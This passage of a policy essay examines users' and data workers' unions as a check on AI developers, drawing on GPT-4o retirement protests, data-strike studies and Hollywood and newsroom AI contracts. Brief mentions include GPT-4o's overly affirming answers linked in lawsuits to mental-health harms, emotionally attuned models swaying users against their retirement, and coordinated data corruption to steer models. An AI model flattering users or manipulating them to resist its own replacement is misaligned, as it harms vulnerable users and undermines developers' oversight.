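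The bargaining unit would have to exclude bots and fake accounts. Real users can have conflicting interests. People who earn money from their videos may want different rules from people who only watch, so Garden suggests either separate agreements or one agreement that needs a majority in each group. Advertisers are a harder case because many of them profit from the tracking that users object to. Garden would at least give business users their own unions, and she sees a case for leaving them out, although platforms can exploit small businesses too.

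### Who would pay?

Labour unions usually deduct dues from wages, and the raises they win typically more than cover the cost. Most platform users earn no wages from the platform and are used to paying nothing. A union could persuade the company to cut off users who fell behind on their dues, but this would be unpopular. Garden also worries that a union short of money would push for users to be paid for their data just so it could deduct dues from the payments.

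She finds it more promising to make the platform pay a fixed sum for each user. This would give the union a reliable income, though the union might look like a company union. The government could instead give every user a voucher to spend on the union of their choice. Vouchers seem better where several unions compete, because a union that ignored its members would lose money.

### What would the company have to do?

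A users' union could bargain with one company or across the whole sector. Workers often prefer sectoral bargaining because an employer that raises wages alone may have to raise its prices, and so lose customers. Garden doubts that platforms face quite the same pressure, but many people use several platforms and want much the same from each, so a sectoral agreement would save them from negotiating the same points repeatedly.

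At a minimum, companies would have to inform and consult the union, as they do with European works councils, which have no veto. A stronger law would bar a company from carrying out certain decisions until bargaining had finished. Garden opposes copying the American rule that lets an employer impose its terms after a deadlock, which rewards employers for holding out. New unions often need more than a year to reach a first contract, and some never get one. Garden suggests requiring the union's consent to changes, or letting either side call in a mediator or arbitrator. Arbitration looks more workable, since a platform that needed consent for every change could not respond quickly to a new kind of scam.

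To bargain well, the union would need to know what the company was planning. An American employer that says it cannot afford a raise has to show its workers' union financial records to prove it. Garden would give platform unions a similar right to information, and a public agency could restrict who saw any trade secrets.

Users might then ratify the agreement in a yes-or-no vote. Alternatively, an agency could check that the two sides had bargained in good faith and agreed on a means of enforcement. A third version would be less like bargaining, because the union and the company would present their cases to a public body, which would set the terms itself by regulation.

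### Would enough users care?

Platforms differ from workplaces in more than size. Most people spend less time on social media than at work and are less likely to see it as a source of life's necessities. Garden accepts that this makes solidarity harder to build. If most users ignored the union, a small group with unusual tastes, or one that wanted to use the platform to undermine democracy, could take control of it. If only 1 per cent of Facebook's 196 million users voted, fewer than a million votes would be enough to win.

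Garden replies that private ownership already carries the same risks. That is fair, but it does not show that a barely noticed election would produce anyone better. The local groups she proposes might help if people joined them. She also warns that legal rights alone would leave the union with a ceremonial role, so she wants the law to protect user strikes and boycotts as well.

### Unions based on where people live

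Eli Freedman's *Data Unions* (2023), a student note in the California Law Review, also proposes elected unions, but they would control people's data rather than bargain over all of a platform's rules. Data would go to the union first, and companies and government agencies would have to negotiate over its use. A union could, for example, refuse to supply immigration authorities or demand to know how an algorithm worked before providing data for it. Unlike Posner and Weyl, Freedman does not want the unions to win payments for members, because payment would encourage people to hand over even more data.

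Freedman mainly favours unions based on geography, because one person's location data also reveals a lot about the neighbours. If everyone in an area belonged to one union, the same policy would cover them all. Local unions could be part of state, regional and national ones, so that a small town would share the bargaining power of a large city. People could instead choose among national unions with different policies, but then neighbours might have different rules.

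This deals with the problem of outsiders better than Garden's design does, at least for location data. It works less well for data about age, income or taste, because people with similar habits live all over the country. Only a national policy would cover them all, and a national union would be as large and remote as Garden's.

Companies would pay the union for access to data, which would solve the problem of dues. But this would give the union's leaders a financial reason to release more data, the same incentive that Freedman objects to giving individuals. The note also leaves open whether Congress would have to create the unions or people could start them with an app, and whether the public knows enough about data to vote on it.

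### A union of chatbot users

Garden suggests that others could extend her idea to dating apps, period trackers and smart speakers, whose makers collect very sensitive data. AI chatbot developers collect such data too. They also bill many of their users every month, which gives them a way to collect dues that free social networks lack. However, people mostly use chatbots alone, which makes organising harder, and they have no friends on the service to keep them from moving to a rival.

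Users sometimes organise elsewhere. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular model, from ChatGPT in August 2025, it reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

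In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied what GPT-4o's supporters wanted. Wu used an AI model to sort 61,846 X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a definite demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42 per cent called for GPT-4o to be kept or restored. About a fifth opposed changes to the model's behaviour, and about as many called for users to have more control over which model they used. Only 1 per cent called for compensation or some other remedy.

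People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users, and Wu has not finished checking the AI model's sorting. Still, the demands are much closer to Garden's and Freedman's idea of a union than to the one in which users bargain for a data wage.

The retirement of models is the subject best suited to collective bargaining. According to its release notes, OpenAI has given users 90 days' warning for one older model and 30 days for another, but it chose both periods itself. A contract could set a minimum and give users a way to enforce it. It could also keep an old version available alongside the new one, which is what *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition about ChatGPT's older voice features, asks for. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal from some GPT-4o supporters that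 OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it.

The dispute keeps recurring. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026, according to *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports complaints that the model's replacement is worse.

The right to information would matter here as well. OpenAI justified GPT-4o's retirement partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. But the company had restored the model only for paying users, so the total used to calculate that figure may include many people who could not have chosen it. A union could have asked for the share among users with access, and for the cost of keeping the model running.

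Even so, a union might have agreed with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) estimates that 0.1 per cent of the 100 million daily users was about 100,000 people. A union that answered to all 100 million could reasonably prefer to spend the computing power on newer models. Under the Clean Slate thresholds, a separate union of GPT-4o enthusiasts would have had very little influence, with only a right to be consulted. But if 1 per cent of users voted in an election for a single union and all the enthusiasts took part, they would cast a tenth of the votes, which is far too much influence for 0.1 per cent of users.

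They may also have depended on the product more than Garden expects of most platform users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid". According to OpenAI's help pages, business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it. This supports Garden's case for separate units, since a developer may already treat business customers better than individuals.

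**Safety defaults** are more dangerous to bargain over. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. Fortune reports that some GPT-4o users disliked its successor partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. Those users would have strong reasons to vote in a union election, and they might want the union to remove protections that help others.

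A chatbot could influence how its users vote on a union. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement. Garden wants to bar platforms from using what they know about users to manipulate those users' decisions about unions. A union of chatbot users would need that rule even more, because the company's product talks to the voters every day.

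**Conversations and advertising.** A union could ask a developer not to use members' conversations to train new models or choose advertisements. The developer could apply such terms to members alone, which would suit a union with limited support. The terms would not fully protect members, because other people's conversations may describe them too.

A law could set minimum protections for all users, and a union could bargain for more, much as union contracts can set pay above the minimum wage. In January 2026 three advocacy groups published a model law, Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). EPIC, one of the three, says the bill would stop companies from exploiting chatbot conversations for targeted advertising and limit how they use them to build profiles of users.

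If 1 per cent of 100 million users paid dues of a dollar a month, a chatbot union would have a million paying members and 12 million dollars a year. That would pay for a substantial staff of lawyers and engineers, but it is only 12 cents a year for each of the 100 million users the union represented. A levy on the developer of 12 cents per user a year would raise the same amount without the union having to persuade anyone to join.

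The 1 per cent figure is probably optimistic for a voluntary union, since only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If only those 100,000 people paid, the union would have 1.2 million dollars a year. If only the holders of the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study paid, it would have about 75,000 dollars a year, which might pay for one employee.

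## What could members withhold, and would AI developers feel it?

Dues would pay for negotiators, but an AI developer could listen to them and change nothing. A union needs something its members can withhold and the developer would miss. People outside the firm provide it with data and buy its products, and some are paid to rate and label training material.

### A strike by film fans

Early research on data strikes looked at film recommendations. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people on the site MovieLens. They deleted the ratings of randomly chosen groups of users, retrained a recommender system on the rest, and measured what share of the films people really liked still appeared at the top of their lists.

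In the simulation, strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the site, while boycotters deleted their ratings and left. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 per cent of the films people liked. A boycott by 30 per cent of users cut this to 53.9 per cent, while a strike by the same share cut it only to 76.7 per cent.

Almost all of the boycott's effect came from lost customers. If 30 per cent of users left and the recommendations stayed just as good for everyone else, the score would fall to about 54.2. The missing data lowered it by only another 0.3 points.

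Vincent and colleagues think the 0.7-point drop caused by the strike was more damaging than it looks. Ranking films by their average rating was only 1.4 points worse than recommending them personally, so the strike removed half the benefit of personalisation. At Netflix, that benefit is worth about a billion dollars in revenue. They also consider 30 per cent a realistic turnout, because surveys found that 28 to 35 per cent of consumers had chosen or avoided products for political reasons. This seems optimistic, since those people did not all join the same campaign.

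Strikes did less damage to a larger system. With 20 million ratings, a 30 per cent strike removed 37 per cent of the benefit of personalisation. Users who kept their data in the system lost only 4.2 per cent of the benefit, compared with 25.4 per cent in the smaller dataset, probably because many of them had similar tastes to the strikers. The strikers bore most of the loss because the system no longer had data on their tastes.

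In the film strike, the damage that held up best as the dataset grew was the worse service that strikers themselves received. A data strike against a chatbot would do little damage of this kind. A recommender needs a customer's own history to serve that customer well, but a chatbot can give good answers to someone who contributed nothing to its training.

Strikes by people with something in common were more promising. When half the women in the simulation withdrew their ratings, results got worse by 0.38 per cent for the other women and by 0.09 per cent for everyone else. Speakers of a small language might similarly damage a developer's product in their own market. But this would make the product worse for their own community, which could put people off joining.

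### Blocking the crawlers

Website owners have already tried something close to a data strike on language models. Since mid-2023, many have edited a file called robots.txt to tell AI developers' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what developers would lose by obeying. They took a large collection of web text and removed every document from sites that blocked these crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the text by 8 per cent. They trained one small language model on the full collection and another on the reduced one.

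The first model averaged 42.5 per cent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the second averaged 42.8. When 1,158 news publishers were also removed, the average was 42.6. The developer would therefore have lost nothing measurable.

One reason is that other sites republish the same material, and a publisher that blocks its own site cannot block all the copies. Before the removal, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times* website. Afterwards, 0.267 per cent still did, about three-quarters as many.

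The reduced model was worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at resisting false claims. A further experiment found a noticeable loss of medical knowledge, so medical publishers may have more leverage than newspapers.

The models were very small by 2026 standards. Both scored 32 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25 per cent, so they may have been too weak to show what a better model would lose. The experiment also did not test chatbots that look up current news, which need new articles every day.

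### Why one contributor hardly matters

Extra data usually improves a model less as the dataset grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the amount of training data. If a billion people contribute equally and one leaves, the error rises by about one part in ten billion. If a tenth of them leave, it rises by about 1 per cent, and if nine-tenths leave, by about 26 per cent.

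Suppose the nine-tenths belong to nine equal groups. If each group negotiates separately while the others keep supplying data, each can threaten a loss of about 1 per cent, or 9.5 per cent in total. If they negotiate together, they can threaten a loss of 26 per cent. Acting together therefore gives data producers more leverage, as it does workers, but only at an enormous scale, because a small strike removes the data that the developer needs least.

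Members also cannot take back what a model has already learned. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting old data hurts a company only if it must also retrain or delete the models built on that data. Otherwise the company can keep the benefit in the model's weights, which the paper calls "data laundering". Regulators can sometimes prevent this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

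Without an order like that, a refusal affects only future training. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that some developers ignore opt-outs, and that the owner of a work cannot find every copy online or opt out of every AI system. A steelworkers' strike stops production the same day, but during a data strike the developer can keep selling its existing models and train new ones on old data. The developer's fallback in the bargaining model is therefore high, at least for a while.

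### Helping a rival, or steering the model

Members can also give their data to a competitor, which Vincent and colleagues call "conscious data contribution". Diminishing returns to data help a small group here, since about a fifth of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80 per cent of the best possible performance. Members could do this while still using the original product, but they would need a legal right or a practical way to export their data.

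This would work best for a small rival that lacked data. A large rival probably already has most of the same web text, and a start-up with good data would still need the money and computing power to train a competitive model. Vincent and colleagues also discuss deliberately corrupting data, which is deceptive, may be illegal and can harm other users.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a group could influence a model by coordinating changes to its members' data. The experiments used almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform and a language model that tagged each CV with skills. Over more than 2,000 training runs, groups of fewer than a hundred people could reliably steer how the model classified certain CVs. Groups that could change only the CV text, not the skill tags, needed a few hundred people. One person acting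 alone had almost no lasting influence because each CV was such a small part of the data.

The result looks much better for small groups than the film simulation does, but these groups were only trying to change one kind of output, not make the whole system worse. That kind of control could help freelancers get a fairer classification from a platform. It would do little for a union that wanted a developer to publish its safety tests, because a company has no reason to concede an unrelated demand unless the group can also cause it a loss.

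Later work examines less orderly groups. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that coordination can matter more than size: a group supplying 0.25 per cent of the data, with 10 per cent noise in how members carried out the plan, outperformed a group twice as large with 40 per cent noise. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) extends the CV experiment to two groups with separate targets. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) study several groups acting at once, which they consider closer to real campaigns. They show how each group can estimate its chances while knowing only part of what the others are doing. Good organisation may therefore partly make up for small numbers, but these studies do not test whether a company would negotiate.

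### Cancelling subscriptions

The film simulation suggests that users have more leverage when they stop using a service than when they withhold data. Users were already using this tactic long before chatbots. In 2009 users of the Spanish social network Tuenti threatened a strike over its terms of service, and in 2015 Reddit users disrupted the site in support of a dismissed employee, according to casilli.fr's *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018).

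The clearest success of a user protest against an AI developer is the return of GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI has since said that some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also credits their feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and giving users more control over tone. So the protest won about six more months of access and some changes to later products, but OpenAI chose these concessions itself and could withdraw them.

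OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A petition to save the model grew from about 12,500 signatures to 21,900 in roughly two weeks, according to a summary on the website The Gentle Light, and some paying users said they might cancel. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes plans for demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. In a press release, #keep4o (2026) demanded access to the older models, publication of their weights and a signed apology from OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the planned date.

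The money at stake helps to explain why. If all 21,900 people who signed had been paying 20 dollars a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about 5.3 million dollars a year, a small loss for a company that wanted to concentrate on its newer models. OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). Keeping the model might have cost it more than the cancellations.

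Some of the most attached users also looked for substitutes. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on people trying to recreate the model. OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o through its API, which lets programmers build on its models, so anyone who used it to rebuild the chatbot remained a customer.

QuitGPT is a much larger campaign with a different complaint. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes it as a youth-led boycott driven by concern about OpenAI's power and influence, while the company was considering going public. One grievance is political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump, and another $25 million to a group that campaigns for lighter AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman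 MAGA Donations* (2026).

By June 2026, QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. The real loss was probably much smaller, because people who pledged may not have cancelled and many ChatGPT users pay nothing. There is no clear evidence that the campaign changed OpenAI's conduct.

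Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider boycott of technology companies that began in February 2026, recommended QuitGPT on the grounds that successful boycotts have been "narrow and easy". Cancelling one subscription is easy, especially when a rival chatbot is available, but so is resubscribing, and people who sign a pledge do not authorise anyone to settle the dispute for them. A union, unlike a boycott, could credibly promise OpenAI that the customers will return if it agrees to a settlement.

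Getting people to leave is still hard. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of respondents were interested in changing how they used a technology company's products as a protest, and 30 per cent said they already did so. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* quotes a technology executive, Cyrus Beschloss, who claims that everyone who says they are against AI uses it. That is surely an exaggeration, but an organiser would have to plan for far fewer people cancelling than say they would.

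### Do developers still need new human data?

Developers can train on old web text without anyone's help, but in 2026 they still pay heavily for new work by specialists, because computers can check only some kinds of answer. A program can test whether code runs, so a model can improve at coding by trial and error. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that no such test exists for a good financial analysis or advertisement. Developers have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for judging such work.

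Mercor, which recruits these professionals, took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. If that number held throughout the half-year, they earned an average of a little over 500 dollars a week, far more than any member of a billion-person data union could expect.

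Demand for AI training data is still growing. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. In China, a single record of someone completing a real work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

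The work is changing in a way that weakens a strike. 虎嗅网 reports that data companies have moved from labelling pictures and text to building practice tasks, simulated software and automatic checkers. People still have to design these, but a developer can then reuse a checker indefinitely without paying for another human judgement. A strike would delay new tasks, but the developer could keep using the earlier ones.

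AI-generated synthetic data is another substitute. But 虎嗅网 also reports rumours that some suppliers get experts to vouch for synthetic data. If so, buyers still value human expertise enough that suppliers fake it. Buyers are also getting more careful, testing how much a dataset improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data is poor. A developer may therefore know much better than a union how much damage a strike would do.

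### Organising the people who rate and label

Paid data workers have the most obvious claim to be a union, because they already work for money. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which organises underpaid workers behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots. In the United States, CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of technology workers and the campaign group TechEquity, lists complaints about low wages, unpaid training and loss of access to work. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes Data Workers United, a new initiative that aims to connect data workers around the world and support them in disputes.

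There seems to be no documented case in which a stoppage by labellers or moderators made an AI developer change its terms. One difficulty is that they usually work for a supplier and may not know which developer they serve. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, a writer who had lost her work to AI, took a job with Mercor writing model answers for a chatbot. Her managers called the developer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She and most of the other workers in the article appear under false names because they feared retaliation.

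A strike is a weak threat when the client can end a project that quickly. Many of these workers are also independent contractors, whom US bargaining law doesn't cover. Organising is harder still because professionals who have lost other work may depend on this pay and be unable to afford a stoppage. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls this market both "a bonanza" and "bleak".

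Rare skills could still give some members leverage. A developer that needs doctors to judge medical answers cannot replace them with whoever is available, and a delay may matter when its rivals are about to release new models. Doctors would have more leverage than general raters if they could find one another and act together.

They would also have to organise across suppliers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. The suspension may have hurt Meta, but it shows that a large developer can manage for months without one of the best-known data companies. If Mercor's contractors stopped work, its customers could turn to Scale AI, Surge AI or Handshake AI, unless those companies' workers stopped too.

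## What has collective bargaining over AI won so far?

Unions have negotiated terms on AI in film, journalism, hotels and video games. Most of these contracts bind employers that use AI, such as studios and newspapers, rather than the developers that make it. The unions have won many terms on how employers introduce AI into their members' jobs, but very few on whether developers can train models on their members' work.

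### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The strike lasted 148 days, and writers could return to work on 27 September, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Besides seeking better pay and benefits, the Guild made three demands about AI, according to McGuireWoods, another law firm. It wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting scripts, keep AI output from serving as source material, and prevent anyone from training AI on scripts covered by the contract. The studios thought it was too early to bargain over AI and preferred to wait until 2026, Fortune (2023) reported.

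The Guild won most of what it wanted on the first two demands, mainly through definitions. Under Article 72 of the contract (Writers Guild of America, 2023), AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material". Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so without this rule a studio could generate a rough draft and pay a writer the lower rate to fix it.

In one example in the contract, a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The studio must pay the writer at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus a supplement for starting without assigned material, so it saves nothing on that writer by starting with AI. The AI draft also does not reduce the writer's claim to a screen credit. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the result, that person gets the ordinary rewrite minimum.

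A studio cannot make a writer use a program like ChatGPT to write a script, but it can require software that checks for plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent.

The Writers Guild of America East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* describes these terms a little generously. It tells members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but Article 72 does not forbid studios from generating a script with AI. It stops them from using that script to pay writers less, and the studios promised not to publish or exploit AI text to get around the rule. The summary also describes a duty to disclose any AI-generated material given to a writer, but the contract requires disclosure only for unpublished AI text that the studio tells the writer to use as a basis for a script.

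The Guild's demand on training failed. Both sides reserved their legal rights, so the Guild can still argue that training on some members' scripts is unlawful. But Fortune noted that nothing stopped studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The studios agreed only to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

### Consent for actors' replicas

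SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors, also went on strike in 2023. Its members ratified a new contract on 5 December with 78 per cent in favour, according to the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers. The Authors Guild says studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, including training AI.

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) generally requires a producer to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the performer's voice or likeness, in new scenes. The producer must also describe the intended use reasonably specifically. Using the replica in another film requires new bargaining, with the day rate as the minimum pay.

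Background actors normally get 48 hours' notice of a scan. If they are scanned on a day when they have no other work, they earn a full day's pay. Producers cannot ask them to approve the replica's use in other films at the time of hiring, when an actor who wants the job would find it hardest to refuse. Producers also cannot use replicas to avoid hiring the background actors that the contract requires.

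The union got much less on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that look like real people but not like anyone in particular. A producer who used one in place of an actor had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reported that Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the talks, criticised the union for approving such characters.

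The producers agreed to meet regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for recordings used to train systems that create synthetic performers, but this commitment does not require them to pay anything.

### The 2026 contracts

Both unions reached new deals in 2026 before their old contracts expired. The writers' new contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and adds one duty, set out in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026). A studio must notify the Guild in writing if it sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on members' scripts. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

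This is a weak right. The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so a studio could sign the licence first. The studio does not have to get the Guild's permission or share the money. It also owes no notice under the clause if it trains its own system or licenses the scripts to a sister company. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the change as making such licences "slightly more onerous" for studios. Even so, the Guild should now learn of some deals it might never have heard about, and it could use that knowledge in court or in the next negotiation.

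The Guild also had priorities besides AI. Its summary of the 2026 contract calls the writers' health fund a key focus of the talks and projects at least 321 million dollars in additional contributions, including 280 million in new money from the companies. The Guild told members that its negotiators accepted a four-year contract, instead of the usual three, to get the health money. An organisation that bargained only over AI would not face this trade-off, but it would also lack the Guild's power to stop filming.

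The actors made more progress on AI. Their contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, and 91.4 per cent of the votes favoured it, according to Screen Daily. The main changes appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

| Subject | 2023 terms | 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performers | Notice to the union and bargaining over payment, "if any" | Producers do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value"; notice and bargaining follow a strict schedule |
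| Replicas made outside the production | Consent required, pay left open | At least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human performance would earn them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent required | Consent required for films that begin shooting from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific rule | No use where consent is required and the performer could refuse to work |
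| Training AI on performances | Regular meetings about payment, "if any" | Written notice of paid licences to outside companies, and a meeting on request |

The strike rule protects the union's leverage, because a studio that could keep filming with replicas of the strikers would be under much less pressure to settle. The rule does not cover synthetic performers, but if a producer breaks the new rules on them, the union can now seek damages greater than the wages a human actor would have earned. If damages were capped at those wages, breaking the rules would cost a producer no more than hiring an actor.

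"Significant additional value" is vague, and producers will presumably find it in many cases. However, the comparison is with what they could do using a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. That test is harder to pass than a comparison with an ordinary performance.

One clause could extend union terms to an AI developer that never bargained with the union but bought replicas from a producer. A producer that transfers a replica remains responsible for how the new owner treats it unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner agrees in writing to the same protections, including arbitration. The clause on training licences has no equivalent provision, but it would be sensible for the unions to ask for one in 2030.

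### Enforcing a contract at Politico

The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Axios that the union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit terms on AI (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*). The contract at Politico, a political news company, has been tested most clearly. It covers about 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*.

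Under this contract, management must give 60 days' notice before it introduces AI tools that substantially affect work or could lead to layoffs, as The Stand, a labour news site, reports. It must also bargain over the tools in good faith. AI-generated content has to meet the same ethical and editorial standards as human reporting, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*. (The PEN Guild is the union's unit at Politico.)

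Politico launched two AI products without following these rules. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for paying subscribers. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide barred. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that an arbitrator found Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. Management then dismantled the tools, according to Axios.

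This ruling is a better result than anything the Hollywood unions have won on training, because an outside arbitrator enforced a rule against a company that had already launched its product. But according to the NewsGuild, the arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025, more than a year after the debate that the AI had summarised. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so a union bargaining with a developer would need a quicker procedure or a right to keep a product off the market until the dispute ended.

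### Did these unions win because their members were scarce?

A sceptic could argue that these successes are weak evidence of what anyone else could win. Screenwriters and actors have unusual skills and old, well-funded unions, and studios struggle to film without them. Most people affected by AI have none of these advantages.

Hotel workers are the best evidence against the scarcity part of this argument. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes how the union UNITE HERE responded when hotels gave housekeepers an app that dictated the order in which they cleaned rooms. The app put important guests' rooms first, which sent housekeepers back and forth along corridors with heavy carts. In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union demanded a general procedure for new technology instead of fighting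 each new device separately.

Under the procedure the union won, management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before using it. The procedure covers technology that changes jobs as well as technology that replaces them. Displaced workers get severance pay and a right to be recalled, and the employer pays for training. About two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights, up from a quarter at the end of 2019. Las Vegas housekeepers later used data they had gathered to win back the right to plan their own rounds.

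An individual housekeeper is easier to replace than a screenwriter, so this result owes more to organisation than to scarce skills. Workers at Marriott, one of the hotel companies, went on strike for over 100 days in seven cities, and a former union president recalled that technology was the last issue settled. Harrison writes for People's World, a left-wing publication that openly supports the union, but the contract terms are specific enough to be useful evidence.

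Background actors also won detailed rules on scanning and pay, although studios can usually find other people to stand in a crowd. They bargained in the same union as the stars, whose absence would stop a production. The weakest members of a union can benefit from the leverage of the strongest, which supports AI proposals that put specialists and ordinary contributors in one organisation.

Organised workers cannot always get employers to bargain over AI either. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that employers in British Columbia have refused to do so in talks with longshore workers, health-care workers and teachers, though some of these groups would be very hard to replace. Crystal Braunwarth of the province's labour federation, whose member unions represent 500,000 workers, said employers argue that nobody knows what AI is yet and that it is moving too fast.

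At the British Columbia Institute of Technology, a union of 1,800 staff proposed adding AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change and setting up a joint committee. It also wanted the employer to disclose any AI surveillance and to have a person review AI decisions on hiring and discipline. Management said it was impractical to agree on contract language while the technology was changing quickly, and pointed to its own AI council. The union's president was not persuaded, but the union had higher priorities in those talks, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May 2026. The teachers' union asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and its representative said the employer would not discuss the idea.

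The employers' argument that it is too early is poor, because a duty to give notice, or to have a person check a dismissal, does not depend on what next year's models can do. Hollywood studios made the same argument in 2023, and they signed after a long strike. In British Columbia itself, about 10,000 film and theatre workers in IATSE Local 891 have a contract that defines AI and requires consultation before an employer deploys it. The contract also protects workers from liability if using a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Some of its language dates from 2023, and Braunwarth, who also works for that union, says that language needs updating but still works.

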